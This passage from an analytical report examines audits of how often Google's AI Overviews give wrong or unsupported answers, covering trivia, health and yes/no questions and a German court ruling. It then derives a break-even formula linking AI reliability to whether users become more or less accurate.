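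If 10% of overviews were wrong, researchers would have to score about 3,850 searches per group, or ten from each of 385 people. Agarwal and Sen's two main groups were about that size. But their participants averaged only about 40 searches with an overview in two weeks, and many of those would have had no answer to mark, so the experiment would probably have to run longer. It would also need more than 385 people per group, because several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. If the harm were as large as the 23-point loss in Bink and colleagues' experiment, about 70 searches with a wrong overview per group would be enough.

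## How often the summaries are wrong, and the net effect on answers

The sample sizes for such a field experiment depend on the share of AI Overviews that are wrong, and the 10% used above was only an illustration. Auditors have tried to measure the real share by running large sets of questions through Google and checking the resulting overviews. Their figures differ widely, partly because some auditors compare the overview with a known answer while others check whether the cited pages support it.

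### Short factual questions

The best-known figures come from Oumi, a start-up whose products include models for checking AI answers. At The New York Times's request, Oumi ran 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Times article as reprinted in the Miami Herald, reports that the overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when Gemini 2 handled the hardest questions, and 91% in February, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

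Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that software saved each overview and the passages its links pointed to. GPT-5 then compared the overview with the known answer, and one of Oumi's own models judged whether the linked passages supported each claim. Oumi left out any overview whose links it couldn't match to a passage, so the 91% covers only 1,609 overviews. Sampling error alone would put the true figure between about 90% and 93%, but the omitted overviews may have been better or worse than the rest.

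In the other widely reported result, the share of overviews not fully backed by their links rose from 37% to 56%. These figures were reported as shares of correct answers, but Webb's account shows that they cover all overviews for the 158 questions that could be assessed in both rounds.

| | Gemini 2, 158 questions | Gemini 3, same 158 | Gemini 3, all 1,609 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% | 9% |
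| Right, every claim supported | 52% | 38% | 39% |
| Right, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% | 52% |

Among correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, even with 158 questions. About eight fewer overviews gave wrong answers to the same questions, which could be chance. A single unsupported claim puts an overview in the bottom row, so longer overviews would tend to do worse even if each claim were as well supported as before.

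Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on a smaller version that Google has fact-checked. That difference is small relative to the 91% accuracy rate, but 3 percentage points would be a third of the 9% error rate.

The choice of questions is a stronger objection. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong in screening, so overviews are probably right more often on easier facts. But SimpleQA has no questions that require weighing conflicting evidence, such as whether a treatment works. Oumi also scored only the fact each question asked for, so an overview with the right date and a wrong detail beside it counted as correct.

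The Times article also says that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That is roughly 9% of all searches, at 5 trillion searches a year. But overviews appear on only 14% to 48% of searches, which would make the figure about 7 to 25 million an hour, assuming that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA.

Repeating the same test could give a different result, because Google may write a new overview for each search, and one may be right while the next is wrong. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same queries twice for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* and found that the sources behind AI Overviews changed more between runs than the ordinary results did. An audit therefore measures an average over many questions better than what any one searcher will see.

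### Claims and the pages they cite

Xu and colleagues audited 55,393 trending queries without a list of correct answers. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages.

| Result | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
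| The cited pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page gives 2023) |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival |

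The last three rows add up to the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. They couldn't collect the text of social media and video pages, which AI Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

Claims about weather and school closures also inflated the figure. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because forecasts changed before the software saved the cited pages. An overview that was correct when it appeared could therefore look wrong later.

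Other problems could make 11.0% too low. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated how well the sources supported the overview. Only 20 of the rechecked claims came from the largest category, those marked as directly supported, so the researchers can't rule out that several percent of the claims in that category were not. The software also missed about 17% of the facts in the overviews, so nobody checked those.

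The average overview contained 13 claims, so an error rate of 11% per claim affects a much larger share of overviews. Only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, though just 2.7% had support for fewer than half of their claims.

Oumi found that a third of claims lacked support, three times the rate in the larger audit. Much of the gap probably comes from what counted as evidence. Oumi compared each claim with the exact passage its link pointed to, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on any cited page. A claim whose evidence is two paragraphs below the linked passage would fail Oumi's test but pass the other. Both tests are valid, but Oumi's is closer to what a person does when they tap a link and glance at the highlighted text.

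### Why "unsupported" doesn't mean "false"

A claim is unsupported if the cited pages don't back it up, and false if it doesn't match the facts. An overview may include a true claim that the model learned in training but cite a page that doesn't contain it. For example, AXS may well have been selling Coachella tickets even if the cited page didn't show it.

The opposite error, repeating a false claim from the cited page, is harder for a reader to catch. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters. A day later, Google listed him as the leading hot-dog-eating technology journalist and cited the win. That answer would have passed a grounding check because the cited page supported it.

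In Oumi's figures, the linked passages supported about two thirds of the claims in overviews that gave a right answer and about half of the claims in those that gave a wrong one. Support from the linked passages is therefore a weak sign that an overview is correct.

Sometimes the overview cites an accurate page but misreports it. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction. A reader who opened that link could have found the mistake. Opening the links would have helped less when the overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. It cited a Facebook page that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

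Poor grounding can matter even when an answer is right. A reader who checks a true claim and finds nothing about it on the cited page has to search again, take the claim on trust, or reject it, which would be underreliance.

### Medical questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) checked both grounding and medical accuracy. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI. Doctors had written a marking scheme for each question, listing what a good answer should include and which claims it should avoid. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

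A checking model, older than but related to the one in the SimpleQA test, found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. It was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the researchers' estimate to 56.7% (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%). A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One Google overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages recommended this.

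The support rate in this study is far lower than in the health results of the audit of trending queries, where 94.8% of claims had support. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions may be part of the reason. But in their data, the uncorrected support rate fell only from 52.2% on the least complex questions to 46.3% on the most complex, so difficulty probably explains little of the gap. The checking method seems a more likely explanation. The trending-query audit also included only 74 health overviews.

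The medical accuracy results depend heavily on which measure one reads:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of available points for accuracy | 54.2% |
| Share of available points for completeness | 21.6% |
| Passed a general check for false information (861 overviews) | 93.4% |
| Made a claim that doctors had specifically warned against (2,065 overviews) | 22.2% |
| Sent people to emergency care with suitable urgency (413 overviews) | 94.9% |

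The accuracy score was 54.2%, but missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points, so the score doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were wrong. The marking schemes also expected longer answers than an overview normally gives. Still, a missing warning can matter as much as a false statement to someone deciding what to do. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care, and Agnoli and colleagues summarise such an audit as finding that the great majority of overviews left out basic medical safeguards.

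The most worrying figure is the 22.2% of overviews that contained an inaccurate or harmful claim. One said that a patient could have blood tests every two weeks while taking a drug that can become toxic within days. But the figure covers only questions for which doctors had anticipated a particular claim of this kind. If none of the other overviews contained one, the share across all the health questions would be about 13%. The questions were also long, with a median of 31 words, and came from a test designed to be demanding.

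GPT-4.1 marked the answers. On a sample of other answers, its marks matched doctors' marks slightly more often than doctors' marks matched one another's. This is reassuring about the model, but it also shows how much doctors disagree.

Accuracy was unrelated to grounding (correlation 0.01), and overviews without any citations scored about as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may write mostly from what it learned in training, or may write an answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, but they can't tell which. In either case, the number of links beside a medical overview is a poor guide to its accuracy.

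### When the true answer is "no"

*Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search logs to compare three search engines (Baidu, Bing and Sogou), the AI summaries from the same three companies, and three language models without search. For the search engines, it simulated a "lazy" user who reads down the results and accepts the first clear yes or no.

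All nine systems were right between 73.2% and 78.9% of the time when they gave a clear answer. The correct answer was "yes" for about 69% of the questions, so a system that always answered "yes" would have scored nearly as well.

The average obscures a large difference between questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no". For the lazy user, search results led to the right answer on more than 88% of the "yes" questions but only 32% to 45% of the "no" questions. Taking a majority vote of the first three clear results barely helped with the "no" questions. Language models without search did better on the "no" questions, but still got fewer than 65% right. The AI summaries also did worse when the answer was "no".

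Web pages and their readers also leaned towards "yes" in the medical experiment by Bink and colleagues. An AI summary that draws on such pages is likely to repeat the bias. It would then be wrong most often on the questions that its readers and their other sources are also most likely to get wrong.

The answers this audit treats as true are uncertain. The language model DeepSeek-R1 derived them from web passages that human raters had marked as containing the answer. Three people checked samples of its work and mostly agreed with it, but a passage can answer a question clearly and still be wrong.

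Still, this is one of the few comparisons to test links and AI summaries on the same questions. If unclear answers count as wrong, the lazy user got 61.6% to 71.8% right from links, compared with 56.3% to 61.3% for the AI summaries. The summaries scored lower mainly because about one in five was unclear. An unclear answer may be a good thing when the evidence is poor, and a real person who got one would probably keep looking.

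### Individual cases and a German ruling

In January 2026, The Guardian reported that AI Overviews were putting people at risk with misleading health advice, in an investigation cited by Oumi. Google removed some of its health summaries after an investigation found dangerous flaws, according to an Ars Technica item in Feedbagel's *Analysis Finds Google's AI Overviews Serve Misinformation at Massive Scale*.

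A German case is better documented. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, a Munich regional court considered Google's statements about two related publishing companies. When someone typed one company's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In its overview for that search, Google began with "yes" and accused the business of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and often changing its name.

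The court found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious company whose practices the overview described. The first source, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers. The claims were unsupported and, on the evidence before the court, false. The court issued an interim injunction against most of them.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law usually holds a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone reports a clear violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable because it saw the AI overview as Google's own statement. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that an overview reads as a complete answer, so users normally have no reason to check it. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check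 every link. The judges relied on legal reasoning and did not measure behaviour, but their view fits Pew's finding that people clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits.

The law remains unsettled. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google announced an appeal on 12 June and said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". Earlier that month, a Berlin court took the opposite view, treating AI Overviews as a new format for search results (The Decoder, *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*).

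These cases show that a false overview can do harm, including to people who never searched for anything. They can't show how common such errors are, because they became public only after journalists looked for errors or a company could afford to sue. By the time of the judgment, Google's overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so an auditor who ran the search then would have found no error.

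### Combining error rates with the experiments

An error rate alone doesn't show whether AI summaries make people less accurate. As The Decoder points out, the SimpleQA test didn't cover how people would have done with ordinary search results, which can also be wrong. The experiments in earlier sections supply part of what is missing. The calculation needs three quantities:

- r = the share of AI answers that are right
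- G = the accuracy people gain when the AI is right
- L = the accuracy people lose when the AI is wrong

People gain G on a share r of questions and lose L on the rest, so:

- net effect on accuracy = rG − (1 − r)L

At break-even reliability, the gains and losses cancel out. Setting rG equal to (1 − r)L and solving for r gives:

- break-even reliability = L ÷ (G + L)

In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people with the AI tool were about 3 points more accurate than search users on the easy comparisons and 46 points less accurate on the misleading one. With those differences, the tool would have to be reliable on 46 ÷ (3 + 46), or about 94%, of questions for its users to be as accurate overall as search users. If it were reliable on 91%, they would be about 1.4 points less accurate.

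The video experiment by Møller and colleagues gives a much lower break-even reliability for people who hadn't watched the relevant part. With short videos, their accuracy rose about 27 points with the helpful assistant and fell 29 with the deceptive one, so the break-even point is about 52%. With longer videos, it rose 35 points and fell about 32, which gives 48%. An AI that was right only 60% of the time would therefore have made these people more accurate.

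#### What people would have done without the AI

The two results differ mainly because people were much more accurate without AI in one case than in the other. People who used a search engine to choose cars were nearly always right, so they had little to gain from a correct AI answer and a lot to lose from a wrong one. People who hadn't watched the relevant part of a longer video were right only half the time without AI, so they had about as much to gain as to lose.

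Suppose people get a share *a* of questions right without the AI, and adopt its answer with probability *p* whether it is right or wrong. A right AI answer helps only those who would have been wrong, so the gain is G = p(1 − a). A wrong answer harms only those who would have been right, so the loss is L = pa. Break-even reliability, L ÷ (G + L), is then pa ÷ (p(1 − a) + pa), which simplifies to *a*.

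People who can't tell right AI answers from wrong ones become more accurate only if the AI is right more often than they would be without it. This is true whether they follow the AI always or only half the time. People who reject wrong answers more often than right ones can benefit even from an AI that is less accurate than they are on their own.

Earlier experiments roughly fit this rule. In the table, G, L and the net effect are in percentage points, and the last column assumes that 91% of AI answers are right.

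| Experiment | Accuracy without AI | G | L | Break-even reliability | Net effect at 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, car choices | 92% to 93% | 3 | 46 | 94% | −1 |
| Møller and colleagues, longer videos, all participants | 76% | 12 | 34 | 74% | +8 |
| Bink and colleagues, 2022, featured snippets | 60% to 63% | 15 | 30 | 67% | +11 |
| Møller and colleagues, longer videos, relevant part not watched | 50% | 35 | 32 | 48% | +29 |
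| Shaw and Nave, puzzles, first experiment | 46% | 25 | 14 | 36% | +22 |

The snippets were copied passages, not AI answers, and that row compares people's answers before and after seeing them. In the puzzle experiment, break-even reliability was about 10 points below people's accuracy without AI, probably because some people had solved the puzzle themselves and so rejected the AI's wrong answer.

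The last column is only an illustration, because the 91% comes from trivia questions and the gains and losses come from other tasks. To apply the formula to SimpleQA questions, researchers would need to know how often people answer them correctly using plain links. Overviews that are right 91% of the time would probably help if people got 80% right with plain links, and would probably do harm if they got 95% right.

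The grounding audits can't supply r either. The audit of trending queries found support for 89% of claims, but some of those may be false, and some of the other 11% may be true. The share of medical overviews with a claim that doctors had warned against, 22.2%, isn't an error rate for health searches in general.

#### How far to trust the estimates

The 94% figure is uncertain because the groups were small and the loss comes from a single question. The 3-point gain could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 6. If the true gain were 6 points, break-even reliability would be about 88%. With no true gain, the AI would have to be right every time to match the search engine.

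The loss of 46 points is also an average over people who got right and wrong replies to the same question. Everyone followed the reply they got, so a wrong reply lowered accuracy by closer to 93 points, and a right one could raise it by at most 7. The break-even figure hardly changes, at 93%.

The main problem with the video results is that participants chose whether to watch. Counting all participants avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. Doing so raises the break-even reliability on the longer videos from about 50% to 74%. The higher figure is safer for people in general, but the lower one may still apply to someone who reads an AI summary and would otherwise have guessed.

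Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The confident wording of Møller and colleagues' assistant probably made its errors harder to spot, but some real errors are more obvious. In one overview reported by the Miami Herald, a claim that there were no credible reports of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death appeared directly above a headline about it. Readers have no visible reason to doubt other errors, such as a museum's opening date that is wrong by a year. Without an experiment on a natural sample of errors, it is unclear whether L would be larger or smaller.

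The simple rule also assumes that people would do equally well on the questions the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. If people and the AI tend to miss the same questions, a less reliable AI can still help. Suppose people alone would get 70% right where the AI is right, but only 30% where it is wrong. If they then accepted every AI answer, they would gain 30 points (G) where it is right and lose 30 points (L) where it is wrong, so break-even reliability would be 50%. The car question was the reverse, since the AI gave a wrong answer that nearly everyone could have looked up correctly.

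Finally, the formula counts every question equally, although a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong museum date. If each point of accuracy lost did three times as much harm as a point gained did good, break-even reliability for the longer videos would rise from 74% to about 89%.

An average r can also hide a group of questions on which the AI lowers accuracy. With the featured-snippet figures (G of 15 and L of 30), a source that was right 91% of the time would raise accuracy by about 11 points. If it were right only 60% of the time when the true answer was "no", it would lower accuracy on those questions by 3 points. Whether traction helps back pain is a question of this kind, and none of these audits measured how often AI Overviews answer such treatment questions correctly.
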